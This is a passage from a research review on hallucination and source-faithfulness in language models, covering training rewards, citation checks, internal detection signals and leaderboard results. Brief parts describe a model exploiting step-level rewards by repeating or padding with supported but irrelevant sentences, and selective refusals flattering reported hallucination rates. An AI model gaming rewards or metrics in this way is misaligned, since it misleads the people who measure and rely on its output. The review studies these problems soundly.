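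### Rewarding single reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a correct answer can follow from steps that misread the source. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how often this happens in small models. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about news articles, 67% of its answers were supported, but every sentence of its reasoning was supported as well in only 6% of cases. Many of those sentences were asides that had no effect on the answer. When the researchers counted only the steps that did, the share rose to 39%.

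To find out whether such errors do any harm, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread details. The model got 59% of these wrong. That figure is high partly because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that produced the most errors. Still, the result shows that the faulty steps often reflected a real misreading, which a correct answer had hidden.

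The training method uses HHEM, the detector from Vectara, to check each sentence of the reasoning against the source. If the final answer is wrong, every step gets −1. If it is right, supported steps get +1 and unsupported ones −1. When HHEM finds an unsupported step, the program also cuts the reasoning there and has the model write a new continuation from the last supported sentence. The original and new versions therefore share a beginning. If the original gets −1 after that point and the new one gets +1, the shared beginning averages 0, so training mainly affects the step where the reasoning went wrong.

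A model can exploit the step rewards by repeating itself, because a sentence that restates the source is always supported. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce the reward each time a sentence closely resembles an earlier one. The first repetition lowers the reward by 0.2, the second by 0.4, and by the fifth no reward is left. A model could presumably still earn rewards by stating different facts from the source that are irrelevant to the question.

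These are averages over five sets of questions with supplied passages. A language model judged whether each answer was supported, and the accuracy score measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Model | Training | Supported answers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | None added | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | Reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | Step-level rewards | 79.8% | 62.3 |
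| Qwen3-0.6B | None added | 81.3% | 60.2 |
| | Reward for the answer only | 80.0% | 63.7 |
| | Step-level rewards | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None added | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| | Reward for the answer only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | Step-level rewards | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Step-level rewards gave the best results on both measures for all three models, but the gain in supported answers was only one or two points for the Qwen models. The reasoning improved more. Among the distilled model's correct answers, unsupported sentences fell from 21% to 8% of the reasoning, as judged by a model other than the one that gave the rewards. Training on answers alone had made the reasoning less faithful.

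Most of the benefit came from rewriting after a bad step. Without it, the distilled model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, barely above its starting share. Removing the penalty for repetitive steps lowered the share by only about two points. Nie and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, and HHEM misses many errors in text from large language models, so the method might help a stronger model much less.

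In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method that penalizes unsupported steps but keeps credit for the valid part of an unfinished derivation. They report fewer hallucinations with no general loss of correct answers.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A model can also give its evidence along with its answer, so that readers can check it. DeepMind trained GopherCite, a question-answering model from 2022, to support its answers with quotations, and chatbots with web search now routinely add links. But a citation can fail in three quite different ways, shown here with invented answers about the Bergen fire:

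| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't exist | A report by the "Norwegian Library Fire Commission" | Look it up |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | Citing the news item for the claim that the fire destroyed the children's section | Read the source |
| The quotation is accurate but misleading | Asked how serious the fire was, the model quotes only "Firefighters put it out within two hours, and nobody was hurt" | Read the rest of the source and judge what is missing |

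The last answer leaves out that the library will be closed until March. An entailment model would still give it the highest possible score, because every word comes from the source.

Few researchers have measured misleading selection. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) comes closest. In the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized records of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to use only the record. An annotator scored 51 examples from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score was 2.71 for balanced reporting of good and bad results and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. In this small sample, unsupported claims were a much bigger problem than selective emphasis. Because there was only one annotator, it is unclear whether other readers would agree on what counts as balanced, which is harder to judge than whether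 a claim is supported.

### Quotations that can't be invented

A model that writes a quotation word by word can get it wrong, even though a quotation looks like proof. Signé and colleagues tested methods in which the model's answer mixes its own words with marked quotations. In technical fields such as aeronautics, fewer than 40% of the marked quotations matched the source exactly.

Their own rule for bracketed quotations prevents any mismatch with the retrieved passages once a quotation has begun. At each step, the program searches the passages for the words quoted so far and finds each word that comes immediately after them. It sets the probability of everything else to zero, except the closing bracket. If the quotation so far is "The library expects to", the only choices are "reopen" and the closing bracket. When the passage runs out, the program closes the bracket itself. This method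 needs no training and works with any model whose probabilities are available.

However, the rule allows quotations that stop early, such as "[The drug is safe]" from a source that reads "The drug is safe only in low doses".

In other systems, the model outputs the positions of a span's first and last words, and a program copies that span from the source, which also prevents misquotation. If a second step then writes an answer from the selected spans alone, there is less irrelevant material to cause errors, but that step can't recover a qualification that the first one left out. Systems that return only extracts avoid the second step, though Signé and colleagues note that such systems can't combine several sources into a readable answer.

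### HalluHard: checking citations against the full text

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' citations remain reliable in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A second language model simulates the user and generates two follow-up questions per conversation. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

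Outside programming, the evaluators take five claims from each response. For each claim, they first check whether the cited work exists and whether its details are right. They then retrieve the full text, including PDFs, and check whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In the project's example, a response describes the SimpleQA benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge and cites the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

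Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested at the benchmark's launch in February 2026, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Their successors may do better, since the more capable models tested at launch had consistently lower rates.

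These rates are mostly per claim, so the share of responses with at least one bad claim would be higher. At a 30% rate, about 83% of responses would have one if the five checked claims failed independently. The questions are harder than everyday ones, and an automatic judge that overlooks the relevant page of a long PDF would count a good claim as bad.

HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* reports that web search reduced errors in the references themselves, but claims that the cited source doesn't support remained far more common, especially for research papers in PDF form. This is probably because a model that has found a paper can copy its title, but may have seen only a short extract and filled in the rest.

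Between 3% and 20% of incorrect references also reappeared in later rounds of the conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Hallucinations increased in later rounds in the domains that required citations, but decreased in programming as the follow-up questions became narrower.

Models did relatively well on questions about wholly invented things, which they often declined to answer, but worse on questions about obscure things that exist. A model trained on a little text about a minor court case has enough information to begin an answer, and may fill in the missing details with likely ones. Models showed a similar pattern on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark when the source contained only part of what a question needed.

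### Checking a draft after it is written

A final option is to let the model write freely and then correct its output. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* lists two tools from 2020 that did this for BART-era summaries. One, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, replaced suspicious names and numbers and more than doubled the share of faithful summaries among those it changed. A later method, RARR, finds unsupported spans in a language model's output and revises them, retrieving new evidence if necessary.

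In a simpler method, called Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it. Nie and colleagues compared this with their training method. Self-Refine raised the share of supported answers by 1.4 points for the distilled DeepSeek model, 0.2 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. These gains are very small, probably because a small model that misread the source tends to misread it again. A stronger model or a separate checker might find more errors.

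In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to correct draft answers, given the question, the draft and three passages from Wikipedia. They aimed for true answers, and trained the model to produce the true answer whether or not the passages contain it. The model may therefore correct a draft from memory, and the new answer would be right but still unsupported by the passages.

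A correction step helps less the more often it spoils good text. The detector described earlier caught 21 of 30 bad summaries and wrongly flagged about 48 of 970 good ones. If revision repairs 80% of the flagged bad summaries and spoils 5% of the flagged good ones, about 16 bad summaries remain, roughly half the original number. If it spoils 30% of the flagged good ones, about 28 remain, which is almost no improvement. When a model makes few errors, most of the text a checker flags is already correct, so the revision step must be able to leave correct text unchanged.

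## 2024 to 2026: whether a model registers that a claim lacks support

Correcting a draft requires knowing which of its sentences lack support. External detectors supply this information, but a proposal to make a model "aware" of its hallucinations depends on the model already having it or being able to acquire it.

For a model to be literally aware that a claim lacks support, some quantity inside it would need to differ between supported and unsupported claims. The difference should hold up on new tasks, since otherwise it may reflect a quirk of one dataset. Changing the quantity should also change what the model writes, because a researcher could measure the difference even if the model didn't register it.

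Most of the studies report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported output is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Attention on the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model hallucinates when it attends to its own output at the expense of the source. At each step, and for each attention head, they computed the average attention weight per source token, $A_s$, and per token written so far, $A_o$. The *lookback ratio* is

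$$\frac{A_s}{A_s + A_o}.$$

If a head puts 80% of its attention on a 400-token source and 20% on 50 tokens of output, the average attention per token is 0.002 for the source and 0.004 for the output. The ratio is the source average divided by the sum of the two averages, or 0.33. A head that attended equally to every token would have a ratio of 0.5, however long the source was.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each passage of its output yields 1,024 ratios. A simple classifier learned from labelled examples how to weight these ratios. The labels came from GPT-4o, which judged about half of the model's 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries to contain hallucinations. People who checked 70 examples agreed with GPT-4o's labels 97% of the time.

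These are the AUCs for classifiers trained on answers to questions, compared with classifiers that used the model's hidden vector at layer 28 instead:

| Input to the classifier | Text it judged | New answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Marked passages | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Hidden vector | Marked passages | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Lookback ratios | Every eight-token window | 0.87 | 0.66 |
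| Hidden vector | Every eight-token window | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The marked passages make the task easier because an annotator has already decided where each suspicious passage begins and ends. Without those marks, the lookback ratios transferred better than the hidden vector, but an AUC of 0.66 is too low to rely on for single passages.

The classifier also performed worse when transferred to another model. On marked passages in summaries by LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a classifier trained on the 7B model had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for one trained on the larger model. The researchers first had to fit a conversion from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. Researchers are still trying to monitor new models without retraining, and *LEMON* (2026) uses lookback ratios in work toward this goal.

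Chuang and colleagues then used the classifier to guide writing. The model proposed eight versions of the next eight tokens, and a program kept the version with the best score. The share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o accepted rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. An entailment detector trained on about 700 times as many examples guided the model equally well, at 59.0%. The score is evidently useful, but the program only used it to discard text and didn't change the model's own computation, so the result doesn't show that attention to the source causes faithful writing.

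### Copying heads and stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined what happens inside a model between attending to a passage and writing a word. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector the outputs of its attention heads and of a *feed-forward network*, which processes each position separately. Earlier research had found attention heads that copy words from one place to another, and had linked feed-forward networks to stored facts.

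They defined a context score and a knowledge score. The context score takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most, averages their final vectors, and compares the average with the vector for the word being written. It is high when the word resembles what the head attended to. The knowledge score converts the running vector into word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, using the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as AdaCAD.

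RAGTruth is a collection of summaries, answers and data descriptions in which people marked the hallucinations. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's responses from this collection, the average context score was higher in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, although the correlation was moderate (0.41). Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated responses.

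Attention to the source does not guarantee that the source affects the output, which complicates the idea behind Lookback Lens. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether, in hallucinated responses, the attention heads had attended to the relevant part of the source. The heads had done so in 77.5% of cases, so the model often found the right passage but lost the information before it wrote the word.

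On RAGTruth, a weighted combination of the two scores had an AUC of 0.75 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.82 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.73 for LLaMA-3-8B. These figures depend on choosing the right heads and layers for each model and dataset. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) tested the method on another dataset, HalluRAG, and found an AUC of 0.68 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.76 for LLaMA-2-13B.

Their own method, which doesn't require choosing attention heads, replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and measures how much the next-word probabilities change. It also measures how late in the network the model settles on its next word, which they take as a sign that the word draws on stored knowledge. On HalluRAG, the two measures combined had an AUC of at least 0.92 for all three models tested, but on RAGTruth the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86.

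A much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about each word, did almost as well as the new method in one case, LLaMA-2-7B on HalluRAG, where its AUC was 0.91. For LLaMA-2-13B its AUC was only 0.78, so uncertainty can't account for everything the new method detects. But a high AUC alone doesn't establish that a signal is about the source.

Sun and colleagues also tested for causation by replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. This shows the model needs these parts to write truthful responses. It is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations, because damaging any part the model needs could have the same effect.

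Their more direct test intervened only when the hallucination score for a word passed a threshold, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the knowledge-heavy layers. Acting on this signal somewhat reduced hallucinations, according to GPT-4o, which compared the responses with ordinary ones.

### Tracing a response to sentences in the source

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding which source sentences a response depends on. The method removes source sentences one at a time, keeps the response fixed, and recomputes the probabilities at every word of the response. For each removed sentence, it adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergences between the old and new probabilities. The response depends most on the sentence whose removal changes the probabilities most.

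In one example, Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings. The procedure picked out the source sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the word "two" contributed most to the score. On MuSiQue, a set of questions with about 94 source sentences each, the procedure's top choice was correct about 10.7% more often, on average, than that of earlier methods. The four main test models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

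A claim can depend on a sentence that doesn't support it. A summary that says the Bergen fire hurt two people might depend heavily on the sentence that says nobody was hurt, because that sentence brings up injuries. The method is more informative when every score is close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest marking such an answer as having little evidence, since it came from memory or the passages were irrelevant.

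They used the same procedure to find the heads and layers that respond most to the key sentence, then reduced the output of the top five by up to 30%. The cuts were largest when a head or layer was pushing the running vector away from the response. For Qwen2-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, and answer quality hardly changed. Reducing the output of five random heads or layers in the same way gave a rate of 12.7% and noticeably worse answers.

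This is the clearest intervention of the group because it has a proper control, but with only 200 questions, the improvement amounts to about ten answers. Li and colleagues also write that they chose questions the model had not answered truthfully, which is hard to reconcile with a starting hallucination rate of only 13.4%.

### How much the source raises a sentence's probability

A cheaper measure needs only two runs of a model. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores each finished sentence with and without the source. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the *gap* is

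$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_t \mid \text{source, earlier text}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})\right].$$

Context-aware decoding uses the same contrast to choose words, but here it is used to check a sentence that has already been written. A small gap between the sentence's likelihood with the source and its likelihood with a blank source is a warning sign that the source may not support it.

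Here are four sentences about the Bergen news item. The probabilities are invented, and each is a typical value per token:

| Sentence | Supported? | With source | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library expects to reopen in March. | yes | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| The fire injured two people. | no | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Bergen is in Norway. | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Smoke damaged many of the books. | no | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

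With a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly passes the claim about the reopening and flags the one about injuries. It wrongly flags "Bergen is in Norway", which the source states, because the model already assigned that claim a high probability without the source, so the source could add little. It also wrongly passes the claim about smoke damage, which the source doesn't support, because an article about a library fire makes that claim more likely.

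Bouke compared the gap with trained detectors on the same sentences. RAGTruth has several kinds of text, TofuEval has meeting summaries, and RAGBench has short answers to questions. These are AUCs, with a model of 14 billion parameters computing the gap:

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and related measures, with a small classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
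| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the whole answer's score, which had an AUC of 0.690 on RAGTruth. The method caught additions and contradictions about equally well. But adding its measures to MiniCheck or the language-model judge improved neither, so those two already detected most of what it detects.

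The gap's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and still has an AUC of 0.717. The saving is much smaller compared with MiniCheck, which needs less than twice as much computation as this version and is much more accurate.

The low score on RAGBench is consistent with the blind spot, because a model can answer many short factual questions from memory. Other factors may also explain the score, though, since Bouke had to cut off part of the text in nearly a quarter of the RAGBench cases, and every method did badly there. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the version with a classifier had an AUC of 0.80.

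### What a readable signal shows

None of the models that computed the gap had written the sentences they judged. Yeh and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2-7B could detect hallucinations in LLaMA-3-8B's responses at least as well as LLaMA-3-8B could. These signals can therefore come from the source and the output together, and any competent model that processes both can supply them, whether or not it wrote the output.

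In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a source and a continuation to an "observer" model that had written neither, and recorded the observer's internal vector at the final full stop. A linear *probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, predicted whether the last sentence was hallucinated. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score reached 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. A probe trained on either news dataset worked almost as well on the other.

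These near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the probe would do on ordinary errors. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the hallucinated news sentences on instruction, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may have recognizable patterns. They also tested the probe on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut. On these stories, its F1 was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one.

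Lookback ratios reached an F1 of only 0.48 on the stories, whereas flagging every story would give 0.67 if half of the endings were contradictory. Lookback ratios measure attention, and a writer can attend closely to a story and still miss what baldness implies, so it makes sense that they would fail here.

To test whether the signal has any effect, O'Neill and colleagues added the probe's direction to the internal vectors of Gemma-2-2B as it began to summarize. Pushing strongly towards "hallucinated" gave a hallucination rate of 86%, as judged by GPT-4.1, and pushing equally strongly the other way gave 35%. But the share of summaries with repeated phrases went from under 5% to 84%. A repetitive summary makes fewer claims, which would reduce hallucination even if the model followed the source no better.

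The direction may represent something closer to the difference between new and repeated text. When the researchers ran the probe on a million unrelated passages, the lowest-scoring ones consistently contained repetition. A probe that detects new text would do well on many faithfulness tests, because copied wording is usually supported and invented details are usually new.

The probe uses the vector at the end of a sentence, when the claim is already complete. A model could register a mismatch at the full stop without having had that information when it generated the wrong word. Even a perfect probe at that position would therefore not show that the model had the information before it hallucinated.

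Calling a model "aware" that a claim lacks support can therefore mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. Researchers can detect information about support inside models, though much less accurately on new tasks than on familiar ones. Interventions suggest that some of the parts involved affect faithfulness, but the effects are modest or the interventions damage the text. These findings don't establish whether a model acts on missing support without outside help, or whether it can report it when asked.

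### Whether behaviour changes when the support disappears

The October 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests behaviour, so it needs no access to the model's internal state. It pairs each question with a sufficient and an insufficient source, and a model passes a pair only if it answers correctly from the sufficient source and declines with the insufficient one. A model that ignored the source, chose at random whether to answer or decline with equal probability, and was always right when it answered would score 50% on each type of source but pass only 25% of the pairs.

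In their training experiments, they compared models trained on both sources for every question with models whose answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets. These are the shares of pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B answered with the sufficient source, rightly or wrongly, and declined with the insufficient one:

| Training | Questions that combine several facts | Questions that need one fact |
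|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.7% | 49.9% |
| Several-fact questions answerable, one-fact questions not | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| One-fact questions answerable, several-fact questions not | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| Both sources for every question | 71.5% | 79.1% |

The model in the third row declined 95.6% of the several-fact questions even when the source contained the answer. It had apparently learned to recognize this type of question and decline it. A test with only unanswerable several-fact questions would have missed this problem, because declining would always have been correct.

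Training on both sources for every question worked much better, and it also helped on passages with altered facts. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to respond to a missing fact. Because the benchmark measures behaviour, it can't show whether training taught the model to use an existing signal or created a new one.

### Asking a model to check itself

Developers who can't inspect a model's internal state can ask it whether its text is supported. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes two such prompts for checking a digest against the entries it summarizes. One asks for a neutral verdict of faithful or unfaithful, and the other tells the model to "FIND A FABRICATION", which should catch more errors but probably also raises more false alarms.

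Research on self-checking has given mixed results. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), criticizing and revising their own work helps models on some tasks, but without outside feedback they generally fail to correct their reasoning and may make it worse. The small models that Nie and colleagues tested with Self-Refine improved very little, even though checking a summary should be easier than checking an argument because the model can consult the source again.

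Results also depend on how a method asks for a verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's judgments had an AUC of 0.89 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 for the probability it had given each answer. On TruthfulQA, the judgments were much less stable and depended more on the wording of the prompt. These questions came without a source text, so the result concerns correctness and may not apply to faithfulness.

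For text based on a source, the closest comparison uses P(True), a method of asking a language model how likely an answer is to be true. On RAGTruth responses from LLaMA-3-8B, Sun and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for P(True) and 0.73 for the internal scores in the main version of their method. Yeh and colleagues measured 0.54 for P(True) and 0.74 for their method. The internal measurements thus contained information missing from the verbal judgment.

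This comparison doesn't prove that a model has information it can't report. P(True) tests whether an answer is true, not whether the source supports it, and Yeh and colleagues describe it as prompting another model. The models were also small and are now old. In Bouke's comparison, a language-model judge that was asked about support from the source was more accurate than the internal measures tested beside it. But it was judging other models' sentences, so its accuracy reflects skill at comparing two texts and doesn't show whether those models had noticed their own errors.

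## 2025 to 2026: reasoning models and post-training that overrides the source

Researchers measured the internal states of mostly small models, and much stronger models have appeared since. The stronger models still add unsupported content to plain factual summaries, and several of them did worse than a small, cheap model on the best-known leaderboard.

### Vectara's old and new articles

Vectara's leaderboard, which ranks models by how often the detector HHEM flags their summaries, began with about 1,000 documents. By 2025 the best scores were close. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% and GPT-4o 1.49%, a difference of about one summary in 1,000. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, on its high setting, had a rate of 0.795%.

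In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are easy to follow, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are dense, such as a hardware manual on how the signals on sixteen pins determine how a chip starts up. Every model gets the same prompt, which tells it to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary no longer than a fifth of the passage. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara keeps the articles private, so developers can't easily tune their models to them.

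Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5's rate went from 1.4% to more than 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Both tests used the same GPT-5 model, so the model itself had not deteriorated. Most of the rise probably came from the longer and more complex articles, which generally led models to hallucinate more.

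Strong reasoning did not guarantee a good score. Gemini 3 Pro was among the best reasoning models of the time but missed the top 25, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite-4 came close behind Flash-Lite.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored badly

The suspicion that reasoning causes hallucination goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its ordinary model V3. On Vectara's original documents, R1 hallucinated 14.3% of the time and V3 only 3.9%. The rate was 16.1% for Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B and 3.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was only half a percentage point worse than the ordinary version.

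The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives results for the same summaries from HHEM and from pairs of language models, which followed the judging method of Jacovi and colleagues:

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
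| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The language-model judges scored R1 little more than a point worse than V3. They also rated OpenAI's reasoning model o1 slightly better than GPT-4o, whereas HHEM rated it slightly worse. Half a point is about five summaries, so either o1 result could easily be chance.

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* suggests that R1 hallucinates because of "overhelping", meaning that it adds what a reader might like to know even when the prompt tells it to keep to the passage. Given a two-sentence text about the programme *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 called it "a South Korean television show". Given an article about plants that police found in "an elaborate grow house", it wrote that they were cannabis. Both additions are true but absent from the texts.

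To test the explanation, Vectara chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, and five annotators read both summaries. They marked hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign, FaithBench's category for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. That leaves 13 summaries from R1 and 12 from V3 with harmful or misleading errors.

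The overhelping account also explains why the judges disagreed. A language model that has learned that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean may fail to flag that detail in a summary when the source text never mentions it. With a simple prompt, a language-model judge agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries. When prompted to go through the summary sentence by sentence, it agreed on 78%. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88%.

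HHEM agreed with the annotators less often on V3's summaries, at 70%. Because it had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, the two agreement rates can be used to work out rough counts. HHEM must have passed between 40 and 46 of V3's summaries, of which 12 to 15, or about three in ten, contained hallucinations. These articles were probably harder than average, since HHEM's verdicts on the two summaries differed, but V3's true hallucination rate on the whole set is likely to be well above 3.9%.

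Vectara also put the text of R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 for a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. With the instruction "Let's think step-by-step" instead, it fell to 1.5%. Reading R1's reasoning evidently did not force a model to hallucinate. However, the request for a concise summary may have helped, because a shorter summary has less room for extra details.

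This leaves R1's training as the likely cause. Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara told Semafor (*DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*) that training a model for reasoning can damage its other abilities unless the developer takes care to preserve them, and that DeepSeek had preserved them less well than others. Nobody outside the company can check this by retraining R1, but o3-mini's very low hallucination score on the same documents shows that a reasoning model need not hallucinate as much as R1 does.

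A test with a different judge reverses the order in Vectara's original table, where R1 ranked far behind GPT-4o. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from FaithJudge, the annotation-guided judge that Tamber and colleagues developed. A later version of R1 has a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Improvements in R1 and differences in the tasks may explain part of the reversal.

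### What a low hallucination rate rewards

Small models may really be more faithful in one respect, because they have stored fewer facts to add. This fits Zhang, Peng and colleagues' finding that larger models more often filled gaps in the source from memory. A small model may not add that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city only because it hasn't stored that fact.

Vectara's scoring of the summaries could also favour small models. If HHEM, like other detectors, handles copied text more easily than paraphrase, a model that copies sentences from a hardware manual will trigger fewer false alarms than one that explains the manual in ordinary words.

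Length also matters because a longer summary has more claims that could be wrong. Vectara publishes average summary lengths next to the hallucination rates but doesn't adjust the rates for length.

Refusals can also lower a model's reported hallucination rate. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, and its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only those that had answered at least 95% of the time. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of all articles but declines 5% of them. If it would have hallucinated on every article it declined, its reported rate would be 5.3%. No real model declines so selectively, but the roughly 5-point difference is as large as many of the gaps on the leaderboard.

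Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is a serious problem and that HHEM detects it. That is a reason to have someone else read a sample of the summaries, but not to dismiss the scores, since Vectara's annotators did find additions that other judges had missed. HHEM flags Gemini 3 Pro's summaries more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, but until that happens, it is unknown how much of the gap comes from true additions, harmful errors or false alarms.

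Jacovi and colleagues designed FACTS Grounding, their benchmark for answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, to penalize models that avoid unsupported claims by saying little. Language-model judges first decide whether a response adequately addresses the user's request, and fail it if it doesn't. They then check whether the document supports the response's claims. For example, if a user asks when Bergen's library will reopen and why it closed, the answer "There was a fire" might be fully supported, but a judge should reject it at the first stage because it omits the reopening date. On Vectara's leaderboard, an equally vague summary would count as a success.

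The language-model results in the table above come from judges reading Vectara's summaries, so they are not FACTS Grounding scores. Google has since combined the grounding test with tests of stored knowledge, web search and questions about images, and it publishes an average over all of them. Only the separate grounding score is relevant here, because a model can raise the average by remembering more facts without becoming more faithful to a document.

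### Reasoning before summarizing

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared ways of making a model reason across eight datasets, which included news, chats, scientific papers, novels and tables. They tested GPT-4.1 with a plain request for a summary and with eight procedures that were more elaborate. In one, the model pulls out the most important sentences and then writes from them. In another, it drafts a summary, criticizes the draft and revises it. In a third, it writes several summaries and a judge model picks the best. Yuan and Zhang also gave the plain request to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5.

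With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human references when it drafted and revised a summary or chose among several. But the elaborate procedures generally scored no higher on faithfulness than a plain request for a summary, and some scored lower. The three reasoning models' summaries resembled the references less but scored higher on faithfulness. GPT-5 had the highest averages on both SummaC and AlignScore.

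Yuan and Zhang report a correlation of −0.685 between resemblance to the references and AlignScore, and describe it as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness. However, the correlation covers only twelve systems, and the three reasoning models cluster at one end. It may therefore reflect how those three differ from GPT-4.1 more than a general trade-off. Resemblance to the references is also a doubtful measure of quality when the references contain information that is not in the source, as in XSum.

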